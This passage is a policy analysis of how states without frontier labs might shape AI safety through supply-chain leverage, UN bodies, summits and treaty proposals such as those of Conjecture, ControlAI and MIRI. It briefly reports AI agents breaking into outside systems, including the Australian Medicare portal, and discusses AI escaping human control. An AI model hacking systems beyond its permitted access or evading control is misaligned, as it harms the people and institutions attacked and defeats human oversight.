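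Losing access to the best models could be more dangerous. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, so a country with access can repair its systems before attackers find the flaws. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic limited access to 12 main partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and over 40 other organisations. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute also had access, and the EU got an offer of access after talks. Most other governments had no access.

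The countries that got early access had a large market, technical experts or close ties to the United States. Access does not seem to have been based on need, since a poor country with old hospital software may need such a model most. A government that joined a safety coalition could therefore lose a tool it wanted for safety. June's order against foreign access to Anthropic's best models showed that Washington can cut off friendly states too.

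### Who could bear it, and whether pooling would help

States that export little to the United States can best withstand its tariffs. In July 2025, the United States announced a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly over Brazil's prosecution of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, and partly over its treatment of American social media companies. Brazil sends only about 12% of its exports to the United States, and it did not drop the prosecution. In November, the United States exempted beef, coffee and other foods, whose prices worried American voters. The EU, which sends about a fifth of its exports to the United States and negotiates on trade as one body, could also hold out for some time.

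But tariffs are only one of the costs:

| Threat | Especially exposed | What partners could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Canada, Mexico | Money, other markets, joint counter-tariffs |
| Loss of American cloud services | The EU | Backup systems, if they build them beforehand |
| No licences for advanced chips | Gulf states, Japan | A shared stockpile |
| Loss of the best models | Nearly everyone | Weaker open-weight models, shared cyber defence teams |
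| Weaker security guarantees | Taiwan, South Korea, the Baltic states | Very little |

Pooling money would work best against tariffs. The coalition's richer members could compensate an exporter for lost sales, on top of what they would already owe a supplier for giving up a separate deal. They could also promise that a tariff on one member would bring counter-tariffs from all of them. Since 2023, a law called the anti-coercion instrument has let the EU respond jointly when another country puts economic pressure on a member.

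Money can't replace a security guarantee, though. If Washington hinted that a chip embargo would affect its defence of Taiwan, no payment from the Netherlands or Canada would reassure the Taiwanese government. Some of the strongest assets in the supply chain therefore belong to the states that would risk the most by using them.

A supplier that doesn't need another country's military protection can use its exports to win concessions, as China did in 2025. That October, it announced broad controls on rare earth exports. Weeks later, it suspended them for a year in a truce under which the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a new rule that would have put many more Chinese companies under export restrictions. China could withstand American tariffs and had its own army, and American factories would have felt the shortage within months. No state without a frontier lab has all these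 advantages.

Brookings argues that middle powers should not use their position in the supply chain to apply pressure at all, because that would invite a confrontation they want to avoid. Instead, it wants them to show more clearly that the United States also depends on them, which would give both sides a reason for restraint. This is a sensible way to protect their own access to technology, but it would give a state with frontier labs little reason to accept a burdensome safety rule, since the supplies would keep arriving either way.

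Some preparation would help under either approach. Brookings suggests jointly stockpiling advanced chips, making software portable between cloud providers, and keeping open-weight models as a fallback. These measures take years and would not remove the dependence. Japan's new Noetra project, for example, which is building AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so it will remain exposed to American export rules.

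Even planning together could conflict with membership in Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. Brookings describes a draft US State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, that tells governments they can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. Japan, South Korea and the EU have all signed the Pax Silica declaration, so the wording could cover a coalition of the states whose machines, memory and materials the labs need.

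## AI diplomacy: what these states have asked for and obtained

States without frontier labs have relied on diplomacy to influence AI safety, and have rarely bargained with the chips, minerals and markets they control. Most of them first had to gain entry to the talks.

### Who gets a seat

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration saying that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included the United States, China, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but no Caribbean or Pacific island state. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of only ten countries and the EU adopted the main declaration. Governments also set up a network of public institutes that test advanced models. The Fiji Times' *US to convene global AI safety summit in November* lists ten members,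 of which Kenya is the only developing country.

The next two summits drew more governments, but those governments asked less of the labs. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary cooperation.

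No state needs an invitation to take part in AI talks at the UN. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, belonged to none of seven prominent initiatives on AI governance. That September, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the details, and the General Assembly established both bodies without a vote in August 2025.

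No country can have more than two of the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, including China and many American allies. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, but the Assembly could appoint its members by majority vote. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have stopped the panel from starting work.

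The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026, co-chaired by diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The co-chairs wrote a non-binding summary of the meeting, and governments will meet again in New York in May 2027. Finlay (2026) argued in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks already existed. If so, governments still lack a way to make the labs follow it.

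The UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance are weak states' clearest gain in institutions and money. Rich countries such as Spain also wanted them, but developing countries supplied most of the votes, and both bodies can work without American approval. Neither body has power over AI labs or covers military AI.

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. China presented it as a way to share technology, train people in developing countries and bring national rules closer together. The proposal fitted an earlier Chinese campaign, which included leading a 2024 General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity that had more than 140 sponsors. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that China is also courting other countries with open-source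 AI.

The Chinese offer could give a country like Zambia an alternative, and so some bargaining power, when it negotiates price and access with American companies, much as Chinese loans did for African governments dealing with the World Bank. It would probably be less useful for safety. China would host the organisation and presumably pay much of its budget, so it would be awkward for members to demand limits on Chinese labs there. Members might also have to choose sides in the split described in a 2026 Brookings briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

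### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

By September 2026, AI safety had become a mainstream subject at the UN. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week, up from three in 2017. Weak states were not solely responsible for this change. AI agents had broken into outside systems over the summer, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for a slowdown in September, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

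Norway and Finland launched a joint appeal on 21 September. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories make three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and qualified evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.
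2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating" an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

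*Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes the appeal as a call for binding international oversight, but the appeal's wording is weaker. The word "mandatory" appears only in the request to companies. The signatories don't ask any government to pass a law, so a lab could claim to comply by making its own tests compulsory for its own staff. When they request an institution, they ask governments only to explore the idea. They also set no deadline, define no threshold, and don't mention the United States or China.

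Such modest wording made the appeal easy to sign. Twenty states and the European Commission were on the first list:

| Group | First signatories |
|---|---|
| Middle powers with a bottleneck input or a large market | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Spain, United Arab Emirates |
| Middle powers with neither | Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye |
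| Small or poor states | Bahrain, Iceland, Kenya, Moldova |

These groupings are rough. Estonia and Latvia are small, but they are part of the EU's market. The United Arab Emirates is in the first group because it has energy and money for data centres.

Fifteen of the twenty states are rich, and none is on the UN's list of least developed countries. No Caribbean state signed at the launch, and neither did any of the small Pacific islands that had been prominent in the climate talks. Important suppliers were also missing. South Korea, which makes most of the memory for AI processors, did not sign, and neither did Japan or India. The Netherlands did sign, but this didn't bring ASML's machines into the negotiation, because the signatories made no offers or threats.

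The Call remained open, and by 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed it. Gaining twelve states in two months is respectable growth, but five sixths of the UN's members had still not signed. The Call has given governments a common set of requests to repeat, so it has influenced wording, at least among those who agree with it. Getting any of that wording into a text that the United States or China also accepts would be a larger achievement.

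### Treaty proposals and the Paris Call

Two of the first signatories wanted to go further. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye told the General Assembly on 22 September that a common legal framework for AI was "long overdue" and urged governments to move faster towards a UN convention (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). Four days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards".

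Balakrishnan was cautious, saying that governments must explore all options, "including the idea" of such a convention. He named three dangers: losing control of autonomous systems, the use of AI to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and severe political and economic disruption. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. But he thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money that companies with frontier models could make.

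That judgement explains the choice of a framework convention, which the United States and China could join without first agreeing to stop anything. The drawback is delay, since governments took more than five years to get from the climate convention to the Kyoto targets.

Balakrishnan also said that an international institution might be necessary, and he mentioned the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models. The ITU coordinates technical standards and radio frequencies, which companies generally follow because their equipment has to work together. A similar body might suit common safety tests, and labs could accept it fairly easily. The IAEA sends inspectors, so a body like it could discover that a lab was hiding something, but its founders would have to avoid copying the unequal rules of nuclear inspections. The recognised nuclear-weapon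 states choose which of their civilian sites to open, while other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept inspections of all their nuclear material. Under similar rules, an AI agency would inspect countries with leading labs less thoroughly than countries without them.

Neither speech came with a treaty text like the draft protocol that the small islands submitted in 1994. Singapore could organise the drafting of one through the Forum of Small States. So far, the proposals have put a convention on the agenda but have not specified what its members would have to do.

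France tried a different approach, asking AI companies to sign alongside governments. By 20 November, 17 states and ten AI developers had endorsed the Paris Call for AI Security, issued at a summit hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. Three days later, Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders supported it. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles before entering a market.

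A company's signature means little if breaking the agreement has no consequences. Macron's condition could change that, especially in the EU, where the Commission can already restrict a model's sale under the AI Act. The condition was still a proposal in late November, and until governments adopt it, a developer can refuse to sign and keep selling in France.

### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and almost no AI industry, but it co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety with the UN on 23 November 2026. The UN's scientific panel had also chosen Barbados for its second in-person meeting that month. Prime Minister Mia Mottley was already known for this kind of diplomacy through the Bridgetown Initiative, her campaign to reform international lending. She had told the General Assembly in September that every state should have the opportunity to shape the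 rules on AI.

Other Caribbean governments had been moving in the same direction. In June, Grenada's prime minister, Dickon Mitchell, told ministers of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) that small states had to respond together to changing global rules on AI, data and trade, according to a CARICOM press release (2026). Safety was only one of the reasons these governments cared about AI, and most of Mitchell's speech was about making the region competitive.

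The UN expected about 150 participants, in person and online, including ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported more than 250 representatives from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*). The organisers excluded military AI from the discussions and devoted one roundtable to access, inclusion and languages.

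At the summit, Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent oversight of advanced models, along with help for countries that could not implement these alone. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, had said beforehand that countries would use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it was "not a treaty" and "not regulation".

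In his speech, Guterres asked governments to develop the framework "within the next year", but at the close he told reporters that he had called on them to "begin discussions". Governments can begin discussions and never finish them, as they have shown with the proposed ban on producing material for nuclear bombs. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall to a successor whom governments had not yet chosen when he spoke. The successor could press governments at the Dialogue in New York in May 2027 and at an AI summit in Geneva that June.

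The summit issued its own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the document urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, which sounds like the Norwegian and Finnish appeal.

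Participants proposed giving every country a basic level of computing power through regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run AI models. Several Caribbean governments, for example, could share a data centre that none of them could justify alone. Their researchers could use it to adapt open-weight models or test how those models behave in a local language. They could not use it to examine a closed model such as Anthropic's without the company's cooperation, because it doesn't release the model itself. The chips would come mostly from American suppliers, so the US government could influence who got a pool.

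The organisers had decided in advance not to negotiate a text, which had advantages for a small host. Neither superpower could block or weaken the result, as Russia did in that month's talks on autonomous weapons, and an American diplomat could attend without having to approve or reject anything.

But no government left Bridgetown with a new obligation. A call to invest more sets no amount or deadline for Germany, so Barbados can't later show that Germany broke a promise. The small islands got much more from Cancún in 2010, where governments formally committed to reviewing the temperature limit. Bridgetown strengthened the agenda and produced ideas for institutions and money, but a pool of chips counts as third-level influence only once somebody has paid for it.

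Mottley's own demands were more specific. In a public conversation with Guterres, she agreed that a frontier lab should have to pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off its access to a lab's models in an emergency. She said this "has to be a condition of the sale".

Barbados could try to obtain the kill switch without a treaty. It could write the condition into its government contracts, and a lab might accept because it would lose little by doing so. Caribbean governments could insist on the same clause together, so that a supplier could not favour the least demanding customer. But the switch would only stop the models that Barbados had chosen to use. OpenAI's agent reached the Australian Medicare portal from outside, and Australia could not have prevented that by cancelling a subscription. Compensation would be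 even harder to obtain, because a bank in Bridgetown would need a court that could make an American company pay.

### Trading safety for access

Mottley told the summit that safety and inclusion were inseparable, since a country that can't understand or regulate AI systems can't protect its people. Guterres cited a brief from the UN panel that found models perform worse and can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. A lab in San Francisco may never notice that a safeguard fails in Haitian Creole, so helping local researchers test the model makes it safer for everyone who speaks the language. Low-income countries also have far less protection. Gill cited World Bank figures that count 500 computer incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

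Governments that worry about frontier AI need support from developing countries, which want computing power, training and technology. Offering these in return for support, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with nuclear technology, could bring in states that would otherwise oppose a safety rule.

Such a bargain has to overcome a suspicion that Pakistan voiced at the Security Council on 23 September. The Pakistani foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, said his government took seriously calls to pace frontier AI, which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable models. But he warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping", in which a few countries or companies control access to the technology.

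How justified the fear is depends on the rule:

- **A cap on training** would freeze the present order. American and Chinese labs would keep the powerful models they already had, while a Pakistani company could never legally catch up.
- **Limits on open-weight releases** would also hurt poorer countries, because these models are the ones their companies can run cheaply and without a foreign supplier's continuing permission.
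- **Testing before release** would delay a model by perhaps a few weeks for everybody, so it involves much less gatekeeping, provided that governments don't use a failed test as an excuse to keep a model for themselves.

Suppose a poor country thinks a safety rule would reduce the danger to it by an amount worth 2 but would also take away access to models worth 3. It would oppose the rule. If the agreement also promised computing power worth 2, and the country was sure of receiving it, the country would gain 1 overall. If it put the probability of delivery at *p*, its expected gain would be 2*p* − 1, so it would support the agreement only if *p* was above one half. Donors have put so little into the loss and damage fund that a government might reasonably assume a lower probability. Donors could address this by opening the regional computing pools before asking countries to vote for the rule.

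Some governments would want a different bargain, or none. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, told the General Assembly that his country would not surrender its technological future "to paranoia". President Javier Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate AI preemptively and to limit the liability of companies using AI agents, nearly the opposite of what Mottley wants. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models. The Democratic Republic of Congo supported the UN Dialogue and a proposed fund for AI capacity, and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. South Africa, which had signed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, also linked AI to its minerals. Congo and South Africa have at least begun to mention things that other countries want from them, though cobalt gives Congo little power over AI labs.

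The powerful states and their companies would find it much easier to grant access than safety. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit by video that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but also that it needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South. Microsoft sells the cloud services that much of that spread would depend on. China also gains users and goodwill when other countries adopt its open-source models. A coalition that asks for both access and safety could therefore receive training courses and discounted computing while the labs carried on as before. The Bridgetown Call to Action already leans toward access, since its main request is for investment.

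To avoid this, the coalition would have to make its acceptance of the help, or something else the suppliers wanted, conditional on the safety rule. Poor countries would find it hard to refuse help they need, so richer members might have to withhold something of their own, such as easier terms for selling AI services in their markets.

### How the United States and China responded

Guterres told the competing powers on 23 September that the world could not afford a "race to the bottom on AI safety", Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reported. The next day, President Xi Jinping met President Trump at the White House. Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

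Xi's phrase resembles the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, whose signatories wrote that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. The resemblance shows little, because many governments, including China's, had used similar language for years, and a leader can favour human control without letting foreigners inspect a lab. Still, it gives a coalition a principle that China has endorsed at the highest level. The coalition could ask Beijing which tests Chinese companies run to ensure human control.

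The American government has been more openly opposed to international rules. It had already refused the Paris statement and voted against the UN panel's membership. At home, Trump hosted technology executives in September who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety. An AFP report in the Express Tribune called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the two powers compete for the lead. The United States still planned to send a senior diplomat to the Bridgetown meeting, which had no negotiated outcome and was presumably easier to attend.

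The most promising change in conduct came from the United States and China's own talks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to keep discussing AI safety and had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Experts told Lim and Kok that the two countries could cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite mistrust and American accusations that China had stolen AI technology. *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) reported that analysts also saw both shared danger and competition.

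The evidence so far doesn't show that other states brought this about. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, the day before Norway and Finland published their appeal and two months before Bridgetown. Earlier pressure from other governments may have helped, but America and China had plenty of their own reasons to worry about an AI agent attacking a power grid or a bank.

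| Initiative | Influence by early December 2026 | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | Agenda and institutions | Power to require anything of a lab |
| Call for Control | Agenda, and wording shared by 32 states | American or Chinese agreement |
| Singapore's and Türkiye's conventions | Agenda | A draft treaty |
| Paris Call for AI Security | Wording that some developers accept | A penalty for companies that refuse to sign |
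| Bridgetown summit | Agenda, and proposals for shared computing | Obligations and guaranteed money |
| US–China alert system | A possible change in conduct, with no clear link to other states' pressure | An agreed system, and a way to warn other countries |

Most of these initiatives were less than three months old, so it is too early to treat their failure to change a lab's conduct as final. The 1.5°C campaign in the climate talks could not have been judged fairly three months after Poznań either. But governments have less time to act on AI, and the alert system shows what they could lose by leaving the matter to Washington and Beijing. If an American AI agent broke into another Australian database, a hotline between those two capitals would not by itself alert Australia.

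## Proposals for a coalition that acts before the United States and China agree

Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, want some states without frontier labs to act before the United States and China finish their alert system, instead of waiting to ask to join it. They have drafted a treaty that middle powers could bring into force on their own. Members would use it to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence, AI that is far more capable than people at almost everything. Critics doubt that this could work, and some have proposed other uses for whatever leverage middle powers have.

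### The Conjecture and ControlAI plan

A middle power can't win a race to superintelligence and can't stop one by itself. It could ally with a superpower and hope to keep its independence after the superpower wins. Conjecture and ControlAI call this the "Vassal's Wager" and consider it a poor bet, partly because the superpower might lose control of the AI it builds.

Under their treaty, members would agree beforehand which AI research is too dangerous and how to respond to it:

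1. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty, and imports of AI services from them.
2. If a country pursues more dangerous research, members move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation.
3. All members impose each penalty together, so that they share the burden of any retaliation.
4. In extreme cases, members treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves.

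A country could avoid the penalties by accepting limits on AI development and letting others verify them. Conjecture and ControlAI expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows. Eventually, either the United States or China could badly weaken the other by joining first, so both might prefer to stop.

An embargo that would deter a government from racing when success looks remote may fail a few years later. Suppose a government thinks that superintelligence would be worth 1,000 to it and that it has a probability *q* of getting there first. Racing is then worth 1,000*q* on average, so a penalty of 100 will deter it only if *q* is below 10%. Conjecture and ControlAI accept that deterrence weakens as success looks more likely, and say that even complete isolation might not deter a superpower that believed it was close. A coalition would therefore have to form early, when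 fewer governments are worried enough to join.

The self-defence clause has a weak legal basis. The UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may act shortly before an attack, but training a model in Texas is not an attack, even if it is reckless. Members also can't remove an outsider's rights under the Charter by signing a treaty among themselves. The threat is hard to believe, since the United States and China have nuclear weapons and most EU countries depend on the United States for their defence. The clause could also put off governments that might have accepted the trade measures.

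### Who could bring the treaty into force

The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. The shares below use World Bank figures for 2024, with GDP at market exchange rates.

| Group | World GDP | World population | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU alone | 17% | 6% | No |
| EU and India | 21% | 23% | Yes |
| All 39 AOSIS members | 0.9% | 0.8% | No |
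| First 20 states to sign the Call for Control | 15% | 6% | No |
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |

The population rule prevents a group of rich countries from starting alone, and it makes India very hard to replace. If the EU recruited Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh instead, the coalition would still fall slightly short of 20%. India's government would be hard to persuade because it wants every nation to be free to develop its own models.

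The EU and India pass the GDP test by only about one percentage point. They would fail if any one of Germany, France, Italy, Spain or the Netherlands stayed out, or if European currencies fell by about 7% against the dollar. The treaty would therefore need to specify how to measure GDP and whether members' duties lapse if their combined GDP drops below the threshold.

The small island states in AOSIS could make up for the missing Dutch GDP, mainly because Singapore accounts for more than half of their combined GDP, but they could not replace ASML's machines. The thresholds are based on income and population, but the coalition's power over a lab would depend much more on what its members supply. A coalition of the EU and India, for example, would have no control over the chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

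### Why the Montreal Protocol's trade limits worked

Conjecture and ControlAI cite the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons as precedents for the trade restrictions they propose. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 may be a better precedent, since governments used its trade limits to get non-members to join.

Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and to stop exporting to them from 1993. They also restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. They considered restricting goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them, but decided this was impractical. Non-members that could show they were following the same limits were exempt.

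How much this pressure mattered depended on which countries had already joined. Suppose a country could save 20 by ignoring the limits, but earned 100 from exporting the affected goods. If members made up 10% of its export market, staying out would lose it 10, which is less than it saved. At 60%, it would lose 60 and do better to join. Joining becomes the better choice once members make up more than 20% of the market. South Korea, which exported many appliances and cars, joined in 1992.

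The treaty's starting rule ensured that large markets were members from the beginning. It required at least 11 ratifications, from members that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals in 1986. The United States and the European Community together used more than half, so the treaty couldn't have started without at least one of them. The United States was one of its main supporters.

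An AI treaty that used the same rule but counted computing power could not take effect without the United States, which has most of the total. The lower thresholds in the Conjecture and ControlAI plan avoid this veto, but they also let the coalition start with most of the world's market outside it. The United States and China together have about 43% of world GDP, so each would keep a large home market.

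Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for the chemicals they gave up. A lab under a ban could keep selling its existing models, but it would have no obvious substitute for the superintelligence its investors hoped for.

### A plan that begins with Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk of human extinction from AI. It estimates that if the United States alone stopped advancing its AI, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The paper therefore proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that eventually includes nearly every country.

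Their draft limits training by the total number of calculations a computer performs:

| Calculations used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit would prohibit training runs as large as the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and they chose a low limit because setting it too high could be disastrous. They would also restrict research on training methods, because better methods could make a model below the limit as capable as a prohibited one.

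To check compliance, coalition members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how people use them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. If each processor did 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would reach the 10²² threshold in about a week but take two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored group of that size could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily, but would struggle to train a prohibited model.

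The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that runs the agreement. The council could later add states with significant power or leverage over AI development, which might include the Netherlands or South Korea but presumably not Barbados. Other countries would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and reluctant ones could face sanctions.

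Small states would mainly report their chips and admit inspectors. A Caribbean computing pool like the one proposed in Bridgetown would probably have more than 16 advanced chips, so it would be monitored. Caribbean governments would benefit if the labs stopped, but might have no vote on when development could resume. The draft would still be less one-sided than nuclear inspections, because the United States and China would also have to let others verify their compliance.

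MIRI's *Summary* describes how states could, as a last resort, conduct limited cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. *Article XII* of a related treaty text, published on the *If Anyone Builds It* book website, justifies such action as self-defence under the UN Charter. The threat would be much more believable if the superpowers were in the coalition, but it would also worry weak states more, since the target would probably be a facility in a third country.

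Conjecture and ControlAI present their treaty as a complement to MIRI's, whose rules on chips and research could be the system that outsiders must accept, but they disagree with MIRI about how to start. In a reply to critics, MIRI has argued that a coalition can succeed without worldwide adoption if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. That argument favours a coalition that includes Taiwan, South Korea and the United States over one that only passes a population test.

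For MIRI's plan to work, both superpowers would have to fear superintelligence more than each other's cheating. Their intelligence agencies would also have to trust the checks, and training methods would have to improve slowly enough that small runs did not become dangerous. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not yet exist, but the idea has other supporters. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay that called for a verified American and Chinese slowdown, so that development would take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

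### Leicht's case against outside pressure

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that safety campaigners should stop trying to use other countries to control American and Chinese labs. Leicht praises Conjecture and ControlAI for being honest about how much pressure this would take, but considers their plan politically impossible because it has "no off-ramps" for a government that changes its mind, rewards members who defect, and needs very different governments to stay united.

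Leicht predicts that more modest pressure would also fail, because a developer could ask the US government to intervene if an EU rule became burdensome. Foreign rules have the best chance when officials negotiate them quietly and companies get used to complying before politicians notice. That may have helped the EU's data protection law, but AI now gets too much attention for that to happen again. The European Commission hasn't used its new powers to impose anything that a lab badly wanted to avoid, so Leicht's prediction remains untested.

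Leicht's warning about retaliation is better supported by evidence, including what happened to Canada's digital tax and the shipping charge. Leicht also sees a danger to safety policy inside the United States, where opponents already dismiss it as a European import. A foreign embargo would make that accusation easier to make, and Americans who favour testing rules might lose support.

The essay's other main argument is that a government has limited leverage over Washington, and using it to win a rule that benefits everyone leaves less for its own trade, defence and access to AI. Campaigners who recommend this may lose influence with the governments they advise. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, ControlAI's chief executive, Miotti (2026), offers an answer, which is that any government would be acting against its own interests if it developed a technology capable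 of causing human extinction. Leicht acknowledges that some campaigners see preventing extinction as every country's main national interest, but replies that nobody has had much success persuading governments of this.

Leicht wants middle powers to build resilience instead, for three reasons. Criminals may use AI against rich countries whose governments have been slow to prepare. If American labs take over work from people in other countries, those countries can't easily tax the labs to support the unemployed. And if some armies get powerful AI before others, a government may start a war while it has an advantage. Better cyber defences, economic planning and military preparation would help with these problems even if no lab changed its behaviour.

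Small states could start building resilience immediately, because they don't need American or Chinese consent. Caribbean governments could share a team that responds to cyberattacks, for example. But resilience works only against harms that defenders can limit. If a superintelligent system escaped human control, better backups in a Ugandan hospital would help little. Leicht suggests that middle powers might regain some influence over AI development if they first became stronger.

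### Whether members would stay

Other critics of the Conjecture and ControlAI plan worry that members could be drawn into separate deals. Members may promise to share the burden of retaliation, but the United States can still punish India alone and offer Germany an exemption. After Cancún, the prospect of American trade deals helped draw six members out of the G20 trade coalition. China also has its own ways of dividing a coalition.

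The plan's drafters accept that their first version did not deal with this problem. They make three replies:

- Members could impose very heavy penalties on a country that defects.
- Members have to be deeply convinced of the danger. A government is hard to bribe if it believes that even the best outcome would leave an American-run superintelligence in control of its territory.
- If a superpower is only a few years from superintelligence, harsh economic measures could still slow it down while members prepare to deter it militarily.

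The second reply is consistent with bargaining theory. In the earlier buy-off example, partners had to pay the supplier at least the rule's cost to the lab state minus the supplier's own benefit. A ban on superintelligence would cost a lab state far more than a testing rule, so the compensation would normally be enormous. But a supplier that valued its survival at more than the ban's cost to the lab state would need no compensation. This condition is hard to rely on because experts disagree about the danger, and voters may replace a convinced government with a sceptical one.

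Heavy penalties could deter members from defecting but also discourage states from joining. A finance minister who feared that the next government might have to leave the coalition would have good reason not to sign. The third reply is the least reassuring because it relies on preparing for war with a nuclear power.

For the plan to succeed, then:

- India or several other very populous countries would have to join, along with the EU's largest economies.
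- The coalition would need suppliers that the labs could not quickly replace.
- Members would have to manage for years with restricted access to American and Chinese AI, and perhaps with weaker American protection.
- Their governments would have to stay convinced of the danger through several elections.
- They would have to begin before either superpower thought it was close to success.

Small states would add little towards the thresholds, but they could help close loopholes. A country outside the treaty might re-export restricted chips or host a data centre for a company that members were trying to isolate, so the coalition would want even small ports and financial centres to join. These states would face serious costs, because completely isolating the United States economically would cut off American tourists, on whom Caribbean economies depend. Before signing, a government like Barbados's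 should probably ask for a compensation fund and continued access to AI for its hospitals.

Small states also have few diplomats to spare. Chatham House has warned that building a new coalition for every issue takes time, stretches scarce resources and makes it harder for partners to trade concessions across issues.

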